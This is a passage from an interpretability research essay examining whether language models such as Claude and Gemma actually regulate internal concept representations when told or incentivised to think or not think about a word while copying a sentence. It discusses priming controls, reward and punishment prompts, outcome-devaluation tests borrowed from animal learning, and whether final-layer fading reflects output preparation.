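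The second measure used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For "blood", the researcher found four features at layer 40, with labels that included bleeding conditions and ancestry. Such features were active on the copied sentence when the model was told to think about the concept, and almost never when it was told not to.

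The effect was strongest at layer 40. At layer 16, the selected features mostly responded to the word itself, and they were almost inactive under all of the prompts. This part of the evidence consists of examples, because the automatic procedure for choosing features was unreliable and the researcher checked only a few choices by hand.

The third measure used a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a single activation in words. The researcher applied it at layer 41 to every token of the replies for 8 concepts and 16 sentences. When the model was told to think about blood, the description of one token's activation mentioned a literary meditation on blood and mortality. Under the other two prompts, the descriptions for the same token mentioned a sentence-completion exercise or a grammar lesson, which fits the copying task reasonably well.

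GPT-4.1 then rated how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The researcher preferred this to searching for the word because the descriptions were more likely to mention a crimson stain than to use the word "blood".

| Score | Think | Don't think | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Average of the highest score in each reply | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

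Compared with no mention, "think" raised the average score by 54.36 points and "don't think" raised it by 1.16. The rise under "don't think" was about 2 per cent of the rise under "think", even though the average under "don't think" was 30 times the no-mention average. The share was larger when measured by the highest scores, at 10.1 points out of 91.2, or about 11 per cent. Under "don't think", the concept appeared in brief spikes on single tokens and was absent from most of the sentence.

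These percentages don't measure how much of the "think" effect is priming. A rating of 50 doesn't mean that the activation represents blood half as strongly as one rated 100. The scale also probably understates weak representations, because one too weak to appear in the description scores near zero. This is one reason to read the ratings alongside the cosine. But on both measures, "don't think" is far closer to no mention than to "think".

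Other work on Gemma 3 27B supports this. When Kowalski and colleagues decoded the model's activations into language, the concept appeared in the descriptions on 32 per cent of "think" trials and on none of 500 "don't think" trials. Their cosine results were less clear, because in the later layers the concept's cosine stayed above the no-instruction baseline under "don't think". But the activations also became shorter, which brought the raw projection back towards the baseline.

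*Did I See It or Think It?* repeats its comparison between "imagine" and "do not think" using concept directions obtained from pictures. At layers 37 to 53, "imagine" still gave the higher score for 85 to 93 per cent of concepts. A picture of a dog doesn't contain the word "dog", so the instruction seems to strengthen more than a copy of the word's form. But attention could also carry a word's meaning forward, so this result alone does not rule out priming.

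### Suppression could cancel the effect of the mention

The "don't think" prompt mentions the word, which may raise the concept's score, and tells the model not to think about it, which may lower the score again. The score reflects only the sum of these two effects, so the prompt can't isolate the effect of a mention. In Gemma, the score stays near the no-mention level under this prompt, but a mention alone could still raise it.

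The Gemma experiment had no neutral mention, so its three average scores are compatible with very different effects. Two possibilities, again with an invented score for the mention, are:

| | If a neutral mention scored 1.2 | If a neutral mention scored 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise caused by the mention | 1.16 | 39.96 |
| Further rise caused by "think" | 53.2 | 14.4 |
| Fall caused by "don't" | 0 | 38.8 |

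In the first case, Gemma hardly responds to the word until an instruction makes it relevant. In the second, it represents whatever concept the prompt names, and telling it to "think" about the concept strengthens the representation somewhat. The main thing it can do on request is stop representing the concept.

In the second case, the fall has to cancel the rise almost exactly. That would be a suspicious coincidence if the model subtracted a fixed amount, but suppression might work more like a switch. If "don't" keeps the attention heads from fetching the word at all, the concept ends up near its no-mention level, however high the mention would have raised it. The rating scale also makes a close match more likely, because ratings can't fall below zero.

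It's unclear whether "think" brings up a concept that would otherwise be absent or "don't think" removes one that would otherwise be present. In either case, priming can't be the whole explanation, since the instruction makes a difference of 53.2 points.

The results from Claude give some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because a bare mention of the concept had nearly the same effect as an instruction to think about it. But Claude is an imperfect guide to Gemma, because telling Claude not to think about the concept did not push it below the level of a mention. Open-weight models respond to bans quite differently. Kowalski and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to 13 of them. In 11 models, the concept appeared in the lens's top ten on fewer than 10 per cent of "don't think" trials. In nine of the 13, it appeared on 76 to 99 per cent of "think" trials. The teams used different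 wording and scoring rules, which may explain part of the difference from Claude. If the models do differ, a bare mention may also have a different effect in Gemma than in Claude.

### Other differences between the prompts

A neutral remark lacks the instruction to think that is in "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence", but the two also differ in other ways, some of which could explain part of the result.

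The instruction is a command, while Lindsey's remarks are statements. Models are heavily trained to follow commands, so they may attend more to every word in one, whatever it asks for. If so, "Spell aquariums correctly if you ever need to" might also strengthen the representation of aquariums. The result for "X is irrelevant to this task" shows that a statement can weaken a representation, but not that a statement can strengthen one as much as a command does. I think this is the most serious of the differences, because none of the three statement controls uses the word in a command with another purpose.

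Distance between "aquariums" and the reply is unlikely to explain why the remarks have so little effect on the gap. Two of the remarks come before the sentence to copy, so "aquariums" is farther from the reply than it is in the "think" instruction. Ren and Wang found that the effect of an earlier word can fade with distance in instruct models. But the remark that begins "For what it's worth" comes after the sentence and puts "aquariums" slightly closer to the reply than the instruction does, and Lindsey found a weak gap or none there as well.

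The phrase "while you write" is harder to dismiss, because it links the word to the tokens where the researchers take their measurements. "I often think about aquariums" refers to no particular time, so a model that understood the remark would have no reason to represent aquariums while copying the sentence. A remark such as "Some people think about aquariums while you write the sentence" would include the phrase, but it is an odd thing to say.

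The no-mention prompt is also an imperfect baseline because it contains only the copying task. Adding a second task could change the activations in general, even if that task had nothing to do with aquariums. A better baseline for aquariums would be "Think about trumpets while you write the sentence". The replications already have recordings for 50 words, so this would only require measuring each recording against the other words' vectors. The unrelated concept in *Did I See It or Think It?* served a similar purpose, and neither instruction consistently favoured it.

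The Gemma replication discarded replies that did not match the sentence exactly. This removed 712 of the 2,500 "think" replies but only 4 of the "don't think" replies, leaving 1,784 complete pairs. In most of the discarded "think" replies, the model had worked the concept into the sentence. The model probably represented the concept most strongly on these trials, so discarding them should understate the effect of "think". This bias would matter more in a comparison with neutral mentions, which would presumably cause few such slips and so lose few trials. Using prefill, as the 14-model replication did, avoids the need to discard replies.

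### A control that would separate mention from instruction

A single set of prompts could remove nearly all of these differences. Each prompt would list two words before asking for the copy, and the instruction would pick one of them by its place in the list. For example: "Here are two words: aquariums, trumpets. Write 'The old clock on the wall ticked loudly.' Think about the first word while you write the sentence." The researcher would measure "aquariums" under four conditions:

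| Condition | Words in the list | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | aquariums, trumpets | Think about the first word while you write the sentence |
| Not chosen | aquariums, trumpets | Think about the second word while you write the sentence |
| Only mentioned | aquariums, trumpets | Keep a steady pace while you write the sentence |
| Absent | deserts, trumpets | Think about the second word while you write the sentence |

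The "chosen" and "not chosen" prompts differ only in whether they say "first" or "second". Both mention aquariums once, in the same place, and contain a command and the phrase "while you write", with no negation. The "not chosen" and "absent" prompts give the same instruction and differ only in whether aquariums are on the list, so comparing them isolates the effect of mentioning aquariums.

Choosing trumpets might itself suppress aquariums, and the "only mentioned" prompt would help detect that. If aquariums scored much higher under that prompt than when the model had to think about trumpets, competition between the two words would be a likely cause. Swapping the order of the words on half the trials would remove any advantage of coming first, and prefilling the response would avoid having to discard any trials.

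If priming were the whole effect, aquariums would score the same in the first three conditions and lower when absent. If the mention had no effect, only the "chosen" condition would stand out. It would be worth running the test on both Claude and Gemma, which may well give different results, and using both the average cosine and the Jacobian lens. The result would show how much of the representation comes from the mention, but it would not distinguish instructed retrieval from regulation towards a goal, because the chosen word would be stronger in either case.

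## What do promised rewards and punishments show?

"If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" states a consequence but, unlike "Think about aquariums", doesn't tell the model what to do. The model has to infer that the reward is worth having and that it should therefore think about aquariums to get it. If "rewarded" is replaced with "punished", the same reasoning implies that it should not think about them. A model that had only learned to respond to the phrase "think about" would respond to both prompts in the same way.

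Incentives also allow a cleaner comparison than commands do. In a command, "don't" comes before "aquariums", so the model may store "aquariums" differently as soon as it reads it. The reward and punishment prompts are identical until "rewarded" or "punished". Since attention copies only from earlier tokens, the activations at "aquariums" are the same in both prompts. Any difference in activations on the copied sentence must come from what the model does once it reads "rewarded" or "punished".

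### Rewards, moods and donations

Lindsey wrote three pairs of incentive prompts. Each begins "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence" and continues with a good or a bad outcome:

| Who is affected | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "you will be rewarded" | "you will be punished" |
| The user | "I will be happy" | "I will be sad" |
| Other people | "I will donate to charity" | "I will donate to terrorist organizations" |

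The model gains nothing from the user's good mood or from a donation, so these outcomes could have an effect even if the model wants nothing for itself. It gains nothing from the promised reward either, since nobody delivers one.

In Opus 4.1, the incentives gave very similar results to the direct instructions. The model represented the word more strongly when thinking about it would lead to a good outcome. Lindsey also ran the prompts on the other eight Claude models, and he writes that the basic results held in every model, regardless of capability. He shows the gaps as curves across the layers but gives no numbers for the comparison. The somewhat smaller incentive gap in the 14-model replication comes from the same three pairs.

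Both prompts in a pair mention aquariums once, in the same place, so priming can't explain the gap between them. As with commands, though, the gap could come from either prompt changing the representation. A neutral consequence, such as "the page will turn pale blue", would provide a baseline, but neither project included one.

Some pairs are better matched than others. The "rewarded" and "punished" prompts differ by one word, but "terrorist organizations" introduces a disturbing subject that might lower the score for aquariums regardless of the promised outcome. "Sadness" is one of the 50 concept words, so in an occasional trial the model would have been told that thinking about sadness would make the user sad. That would raise the score under the bad outcome and make the gap look slightly too small.

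### When the user does the thinking

The closest control changes only the first "you" to "I": "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded." A second version replaces "rewarded" with "punished". In Opus 4.1, Lindsey found a much smaller gap between the rewarded and punished versions of this control, or none. The 14-model replication included the same pair among its controls, with a similar result.

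This control is better than the remarks of the "I often think about aquariums" type, because it keeps the phrase "while you write the sentence", which those remarks lack. It also keeps "rewarded" and "punished". If "rewarded" strengthened every concept in the prompt because it is a cheerful word, it would do so whoever was doing the thinking. The relevant quantity is a difference between two gaps:

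[S(you think, rewarded) − S(you think, punished)] − [S(I think, rewarded) − S(I think, punished)]

If each word in the prompt added a fixed amount to the score, this would be zero. It is clearly positive, so the model must combine who does the thinking with the promised consequence. The word "aquariums" and the tone of "rewarded" are not enough to explain the result.

Several explanations are still possible. Changing "you" to "I" makes the reward depend on what the user thinks about, so the model no longer has a reason to think about aquariums. (It could try to earn the reward by mentioning aquariums to make the user think of them, but the prompt forbids it to write anything beyond the requested text.) The change also removes the phrase "you think about", and training may have taught the model to respond to the combination of "you", an activity and a good outcome. That habit would produce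 the same pattern even if the model didn't weigh consequences.

The control also covers only one of the three pairs. Extending it to the donations would require checking that "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, I will donate to terrorist organizations" does not change the representation.

### A promise can be a request

People usually hear a promised reward as a request as well as a prediction. A parent who says "If you tidy your room, we'll go swimming" is asking the child to tidy the room. In *Expression and Meaning* (1979), the philosopher John Searle discusses sentences that do one thing by stating another, such as "I want you to do it", which makes a request by stating a wish.

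On this account, the model treats "you will be rewarded" as "please think about aquariums" and "you will be punished" as "please don't", then responds as it would to a direct instruction. The reward has no further role, so the incentive prompts are just the original prompts reworded. This would explain why Lindsey saw near-identical behaviour under incentives and instructions. He attributes the similarity to a fairly general mechanism for marking text as worth attending to. It would also explain the control result, because "If I think about aquariums" contains no request.

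Taken literally, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" allows for a reward even if the model thinks about something else. If the reward came either way, the model would have no reason to think about aquariums. But people tend to read such a sentence as "if and only if". Linguists call this inference conditional perfection, and some have suggested that promises and threats are especially likely to produce it. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, an overview of research on how people understand negative and positive statements, describes two experiments on it by Zevakhina and Prigorkina. They found no evidence that the listener's incentive to gain or avoid the outcome affected how often people made the inference. The inference may therefore be part of understanding the sentence, and a model could make it without caring about the reward.

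One reply is that the model has to infer the request, because nothing in "I will donate to terrorist organizations" asks it to avoid thinking about aquariums. To read the sentence as a threat, the model has to recognise that the outcome is bad and that its own thinking would bring it about. This is a good argument against an explanation that relies on a few stock phrases. It is weaker against the indirect-request account, which already assumes that the model understands what people mean. Knowing that an outcome is bad is part of understanding a threat, and a translator can understand a threat without being moved by it.

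A better reply is that a model can read a promise as a request and still act for a goal. Someone offered money to tidy a room also forms an intention to tidy it, and may forget about the money until the job is done. The test is whether the outcome's value still affects the representation once the request is clear. If a more attractive outcome produces a stronger representation, the incentive has an effect that the request alone can't explain.

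Nobody appears to have tested this on activations, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested something similar on writing. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers used each model's choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings were coherent enough to predict, on average, 94 per cent of the choices not used to build them.

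The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt included a promise that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Both versions implied that the model should write well, and they differed only in how highly it had ranked the outcome. Judges that could not see the promise preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

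When Zhou and Ackerman added an explicit request for effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could therefore write better when asked, but offering a prize had no such effect, as the indirect-request account would predict.

The researchers also found, however, that pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with pieces written for no stated cause. Bad outcomes can therefore change what a model does, even when the implied request is still to write well. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect a learned reaction to harmful content. The same reaction could contribute to Lindsey's result with terrorist organizations.

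*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it. Incentives affected leading models' behavior in a bargaining task and a committee task, where they were part of how the task worked. The incentive had no effect in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted beforehand. The reward in the copying test is also only a statement in the prompt, yet it works about as well as a command. This is easier to explain if the model treats the reward as a command.

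### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists who study animals have long had to distinguish an action done for its outcome from a habit that happens to produce it. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), goal-directed behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the time.

The usual test of the second criterion is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpalatable. The rat can then press the lever again, but no food arrives, so it can't learn during the test that pressing now produces bad food. If it presses less, it must be using what it knows about the food's current value. After long training on a single action, rats often keep pressing, which suggests that the action has become a habit.

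A common version uses two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments by Balleine and Dickinson in which a rat might press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The rat then gets as much of one reward as it wants. If only the action that earns that reward becomes less frequent, the rat isn't simply tired or less hungry in general.

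Contingency degradation tests the first criterion. The experimenter starts to supply the food whether or not the rat presses the lever. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets it, so a goal-directed rat presses less.

A harsher version cancels the food whenever the animal responds. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at it eagerly. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. With no pecking to cancel it, the food came back, the signal predicted it again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. The pigeon's pecking had looked sensible before the change, but a bird that pecked because it believed pecking would bring food should have learned to stop.

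### The same tests for a language model

Both tests carry over to the copying task if the prompt states how much the outcome is worth and whether thinking about aquariums makes it more likely. Let V be the value of the outcome, positive for a reward and negative for a punishment. The contingency is the difference that thinking makes to its probability:

ΔP = P(outcome if the model thinks about aquariums) − P(outcome if it doesn't)

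Devaluation changes V and contingency degradation changes ΔP. If the model acts for the sake of the outcome, the representation of aquariums should follow the product V × ΔP. In the prompts below, the first seven consequences follow "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence":

| Consequence | V | ΔP | Reason to think about aquariums |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you will be rewarded" | + | 1 | For |
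| "you will be punished" | − | 1 | Against |
| "you will lose your reward" | + | −1 | Against |
| "you will escape your punishment" | − | −1 | For |
| "you will get the reward that everyone gets anyway" | + | 0 | None |
| "you will get a voucher that expired last year" | 0 | 1 | None |
| "you will gain two points and lose nine" | −7 in total | 1 | Against |
| "If I think about aquariums", with a reward for the model | + | 0 | None |

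The third prompt puts the model in the pigeon's position, because it keeps its reward by *not* thinking about aquariums. A crude association between "you think about" and "reward" would strengthen the representation of aquariums in this prompt and weaken it when the prompt offers a way to escape punishment. The prompt with two conflicting incentives can be paired with "you will gain nine points and lose two", which uses the same words but makes the opposite choice better.

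Lindsey has run the first two of these prompts and the last, and the 14-model replication repeated them. Comparing reward with punishment is a rough outcome-value test, because only V changes. The control in which the user does the thinking is a rough contingency test, because the model's own thinking no longer affects the reward. Claude passes both tests. Nobody appears to have run the other five prompts. Kowalski and colleagues used only direct instructions, as did *Did I See It or Think It?*.

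Most of these prompts would test for crude associations but would not rule out the indirect-request account, because nearly all of them can be read as requests. "You will lose your reward" implies a request to avoid aquariums as clearly as "you will be punished" does. This problem doesn't arise with rats, which are told nothing and have to learn from experience what the lever does.

The expired voucher is more promising because someone who offers it still seems to want the model to think about aquariums, but gives it no good reason to. If the aquarium representation stayed as strong as under a real reward, the model would probably be responding to the request.

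That result would be convincing only if the model had represented the voucher as worthless. Experiments on people face the same problem. Earlier studies devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill of it, and many participants kept working for it as if from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. When the researchers instead made the outcome cost money, most of their 107 participants stopped working for it. Apparent habits were more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including those who had misunderstood the instructions.

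Combining the copying test with Zhou and Ackerman's method would avoid this problem, because they measure how much the model values each outcome before they offer it. The prompt would promise that, if the model thinks about aquariums, a sponsor will fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Both versions would make the same request in nearly the same words. If the model represented aquariums more strongly when promised an outcome it preferred, that would be hard to explain unless the outcome itself mattered. Zhou and Ackerman's results on writing suggest there may be no difference, although a model might adjust its activations more readily than the quality of its prose.

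## Is the model only getting ready to say the word?

A command to think about aquariums, or a reward for doing so, may also make a model more ready to write about them. The strong representation of aquariums while the model copies the sentence would then be a by-product of preparing to write about them, which the prompt doesn't allow. The best evidence on this comes from the last layers, where the model chooses its next token, and from replies where the model miscopied the sentence.

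### A vector recorded just before a reply

Lindsey records his concept vector when the model is about to talk about aquariums. Subtracting the baseline removes a general readiness to answer, but not a readiness to talk about aquariums. A high cosine on the copied sentence could therefore mean that the model represents aquariums, that it is about to bring them up, or both.

Another of Lindsey's experiments illustrates the ambiguity. He asked Opus 4.1 which word it thought about when it read a certain line, and put an unrelated answer, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model tended to call the answer an accident. It did so less often if he had added the "bread" vector to its activations on the line. The model may have taken the vector for an earlier intention to say "bread", or for an earlier thought about bread, since it had been asked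 which word it was thinking about. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Adding the vector didn't have this effect at the layer two thirds of the way through, which Lindsey used for the aquariums example.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made such vectors for Sonnet 4.5 using Lindsey's method and split each into a speakable part, built from 16 directions of their Jacobian lens, and a remainder. To test which part drives the model's answer, they told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item's representation for another item's at every token. Swapping the speakable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders.

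The speakable part holds only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance (its squared length). If the two parts are at right angles, an activation containing only the speakable part would have a cosine of √0.065 ≈ 0.25 with the whole vector, and one containing only the remainder would have a cosine of √0.935 ≈ 0.97. Lindsey's measure therefore mostly reflects something other than what makes the model say the word. This could still be preparation in a broader sense, such as retrieving facts about fish tanks that a reply would need.

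The Gemma 3 27B replication provides some evidence that the model isn't only getting ready to say the word. The effects were generally larger with the vectors recorded on the concept word itself, where the model isn't about to reply.

### "Don't write anything else"

Lindsey points out that in earlier feedback experiments, a shift in activations may be a by-product of the model's intention to write a certain kind of text, even if the researchers then overwrite that text. He says his own test has a similar limitation. To reduce it, he ends every prompt with "Don't write anything else", which tells the model that it need not write anything about the word.

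The ban on extra text takes away a reason to write about aquariums, but the model may still prepare to do so. If Lindsey is right that "think about" reuses machinery that developed for requests to talk about a topic, the phrase could activate that machinery whenever it appears, and the ban would only stop the model from writing the words.

The prompt templates in his appendix also show the sentence already filled in as the model's reply. If he ran them that way, as prefill, the text could not show whether the model would otherwise have written about aquariums. To find out, one would have to look at the probabilities it gave to other words or let it write freely.

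### What happens in the last layers

If the model is getting ready to say the word, that should show in the final layer, because that layer's output directly determines the next token. The word's representation has returned to baseline by then in Opus 4 and 4.1, but not in any of the Claude 3 models. Lindsey calls a representation that persists to the final layer a "motor impulse" and one that fades "silent", and concludes that a silent representation has effectively no effect on what the model writes.

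He considers two explanations for the fading. The model may suppress the word to keep it out of the text, or a more capable model may be more confident about the next word of the copy, so that its representation of that word outweighs everything else. A cosine can't distinguish between these explanations. In the invented numbers below, the aquarium component starts at 5 and everything else at 12.

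| | Aquarium component | Everything else | Cosine | Raw projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 5 | 12 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Final layer, word drowned out | 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Final layer, word suppressed | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 1 |

The two final layers have the same cosine, although in one of them the aquarium component is as large as before. Both would also have equally little effect on the text, because the model rescales the vector to a standard length before it scores the vocabulary. Only the raw projection, which is the cosine multiplied by the vector's length, distinguishes them. Kowalski and colleagues store the cosine and the length separately, so recordings like theirs could show which case occurs in open-weight models.

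Even real suppression needn't be a response to the prompt. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites earlier work that divides a model's processing into four phases. In the last phase, the model suppresses irrelevant features to finalise its prediction. This happens whatever the text is about. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that "suppression neurons" were densest in the final layers of every model it examined. These neurons lower the scores of particular tokens and may also delete features that earlier layers built.

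Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern. In its last few layers, the top words in the Jacobian lens switch to the model's next token, across a large sample of text and not only in copying tasks. This happens to nearly everything the model represents, so "orange" could change to "edly" at the end of the citrus trial without the model having decided not to mention oranges.

The contrast between Claude generations may also be partly due to the measurement. At the final layer, the vector recorded before a reply largely determines the reply's first token. If a model tends to open with "Aquariums are", its final-layer concept vector will be close to a direction for saying "aquariums". If it opens every such reply with a heading mark or a stock phrase, subtracting the baseline removes the part of the vector that represents this shared opening, and what remains may have little to do with saying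 the word. Two generations that open their replies differently could then have different final-layer scores even if they were equally close to saying "aquariums". Comparing the probability each model gives to the word would avoid this problem.

### Does a confident prediction drown the word out?

The 14-model replication tested the drowning-out explanation with the logit lens. Normally a model multiplies its vector by the matrix that scores the vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens does this at every layer, as if the model had to pick its next token there and then:

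p(layer ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h_ℓ))

h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, "norm" rescales it, W is the scoring matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that the result shows what information is present at a layer and not what the model will output, since later layers may overwrite it. The method is also unreliable in early layers, where the model doesn't yet store information in a form that W can decode. Neither problem matters much here, because the question is when the right answer becomes the most probable one in the later layers.

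The replicators measured confidence in two ways: by the probability of the correct next token, and by the entropy of the whole distribution, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. They then gave each concept word a "decline layer", the average position of the drops after its peak, with larger drops counting for more:

decline layer = (ℓ₁d₁ + ℓ₂d₂ + …) / (d₁ + d₂ + …)

where d₁ is the size of the drop at layer ℓ₁, and so on. A word that lost 0.02 at layer 50 and 0.06 at layer 60 would have a decline layer of 57.5. The same calculation, applied to the rises in probability or the falls in entropy, gave a "confidence layer".

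Confidence typically formed before the concept declined, as the drowning-out explanation requires. But for words where confidence formed later, the concept did not reliably decline later. The correlation between the two timings across words was not significant in any model when confidence was measured by entropy. When it was measured by probability, the correlation was weakly positive, and significant only in Qwen3-235B and one 8-billion-parameter Tulu checkpoint.

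This is weaker evidence against drowning out than it looks. Confidence about the next word of "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" depends mainly on the sentence, and every concept word was paired with the same 50 sentences. The confidence layer therefore varied little between concept words, by 0.5 to 4.4 layers depending on the model and the measure. That would make a correlation hard to detect even if drowning out were the full explanation. The analysis also left out words that kept at least 90 per cent of their peak, so only 17 to 39 of the 50 words remained for each model.

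The spread of the decline layers across concepts is more informative. It was between 4.5 and 16.4 layers, depending on the model. If a growing representation of the next token were swamping everything else, the cosines of all concepts should shrink by about the same factor at about the same depth. Some of the spread is probably noise, since many of the drops are small, but the spread suggests the fading also depends on the concept.

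Comparing tokens would be a better test. After "crook", the model can predict "edly" with confidence in early layers, while predicting the word after "The old" may take more layers. If confidence in the next token suppresses the concept, the concept should fade at an earlier layer at "ook", the end of "crook", than at "old".

### Models that don't silence the word still copy correctly

Silent representations also appear in models other than Claude. In the 14-model replication, they were clearest in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models. The smaller Qwen models and the Gemma models are harder to classify, because some show a similar but much smaller drop by the final layer. None of the Tulu checkpoints shows this drop. Even within one model, the drop depends on the word. For example, in Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" fell back to baseline by the final layer, but "denim" did not.

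If a persistent representation were a strong tendency to say the word, the models that have one should copy the sentence badly. The replicators checked this by multiplying the probabilities that a model gave to each correct token. (Fifteen tokens at 0.99 each give 0.86 for the whole sentence.) The Qwen and Gemma models had a high probability of copying the whole sentence correctly under both the "think" and "don't think" instructions. The Tulu models did worse, mainly because they tended to begin with a quotation mark.

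A word can be well above baseline in the final layer and still have almost no chance of being written. Suppose "aquariums" starts with a probability of one in ten million, and the instruction raises its score by 5. That multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150, which raises its probability to roughly one in 67,000. "Motor impulse" is therefore a rather strong name for what Lindsey measured in the Claude 3 models, which may be only a slight push towards a word the model remains very unlikely to write.

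However, these copying figures exclude the last token of the sentence, where all the models did poorly under "think". They often predicted a comma or something similar instead of a full stop, as if the sentence would continue. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for output preparation, because the models copied faithfully while the sentence determined the next token, then tended to predict additional text at the first point where they could.

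### When Gemma writes the word anyway

Gemma 3 27B copied the sentence inexactly in 712 of 2,500 replies when told to think about a concept, and in 4 of 2,500 when told not to. Thirty-one of the 712 differed only in the style of an apostrophe, but most added the concept to the text. For example, when asked to think about dust while writing "The antique vase was carefully wrapped in bubble wrap", Gemma wrote dust into the sentence. Every prompt ended with "Don't write anything else", Lindsey's precaution against the model preparing to output the concept, but this did not always stop Gemma from writing it.

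In all four failures under "don't think", the sentence already contained the forbidden concept or something close to it, and Gemma paraphrased to avoid it. When "plastic" was forbidden, Gemma changed bubble wrap to "cushioning air pockets". When "bread" was forbidden, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." Gemma apparently treated "don't think about bread" as "don't write about bread", and so failed the task it had been given.

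These slips are hard to reconcile with the high copying probabilities that the 14-model replication reports for Gemma. Part of the difference may arise because the replication left out the final full stop, which is where a reply first departs from the sentence if it adds a clause about dust at the end.

Replies in which the model slips and writes the word can also get into the data. Kowalski and colleagues asked for an exact copy of a sentence but kept replies whose similarity to it was at least 0.85, where 1 is identical. If a model added the word "bread" to their 54-character sentence about a crowded bus, the similarity would be 108/114, or 0.95, so the reply would count as a correct copy and the tokens of "bread" would raise the average. Requiring an exact match or prefilling the reply avoids this.

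The positions at which Gemma represents the concept also suggest that it is preparing to say the word. In the exact copies, the concept was strongest on words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept word could plausibly follow. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The sparse-autoencoder features for the concept peaked at the same kind of position.

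Kowalski and colleagues' explanation, that undemanding tokens leave more room for other content, predicts much the same pattern as preparation does. Words like "couldn't" might distinguish the two explanations. In "He couldn't remember where he had parked his car", "couldn't" is a function word like "the", but a noun can't follow it. If the concept were as strong there as on "the", that would favor spare room, while a much weaker concept would favor preparation. *Did I See It or Think It?* can't distinguish them, even though its model wrote identical words in every condition, because its fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a Y", ends with a slot where the imagined thing would fit.

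At least one example from Claude is evidence against the idea that the model is preparing its next word. In Sonnet 4.5, "orange" was the lens's top word at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", where that word could not come next. The model may still have been preparing to mention oranges later.

### Speakable without being about to be spoken

The Jacobian lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word now or later, but Gurnee and colleagues have several results in which such a representation has a role other than preparing the model to say the word. In one, they added the direction for "lightning" to a prompt that asked whether the model had detected an implanted thought. The model said "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to give the thought's content.

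In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage and had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line, so for a line of 46 characters the right answer was "F", for "forty-six". Numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions than when the model had to state the count itself. When the researchers swapped the forties for the sixties in the model's activations, the answer changed to "S". The model was representing the number to work out the letter, even though it didn't need to say the number.

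The role of a word's representation can also change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 sentences that hinted at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" late in the model, at 75 to 92 per cent of its depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it earlier, at 38 to 54 per cent, barely affected naming, but the model said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. The earlier representation therefore helped the model *avoid* the word. Lindsey's aquariums example comes from about 67 per cent, between the two ranges, so we can't infer the representation's role from its depth.

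A strong representation in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that a model is about to say the word. But none of these results comes from the copying test, where the model has no reason to represent aquariums except the instruction. Preparation probably explains much of the effect in Gemma, which makes slips and shows a stronger effect at positions where the word would fit. This explanation is weaker for the newer Claude models, though they may also make slips that Lindsey's method would not have revealed.

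### What fading can tell us about control

When a concept's representation returns to baseline in the final layer, the model is not about to write the word at that token, but it may still be preparing to write it later. At "clock", the final layer only has to produce the next word, "on", so a plan to mention aquariums after the sentence could stay in the middle layers without appearing in the final one.

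The fading of the representation by the final layer is also weak evidence for control, because it could result from a confident prediction of the next word or from routine removal of information the output doesn't need, regardless of the instruction. A model whose representation persists may still be controlling it, because the prompt asks for a correct copy and for thoughts about aquariums, and a trace in the final layer that doesn't alter the copy violates neither request.

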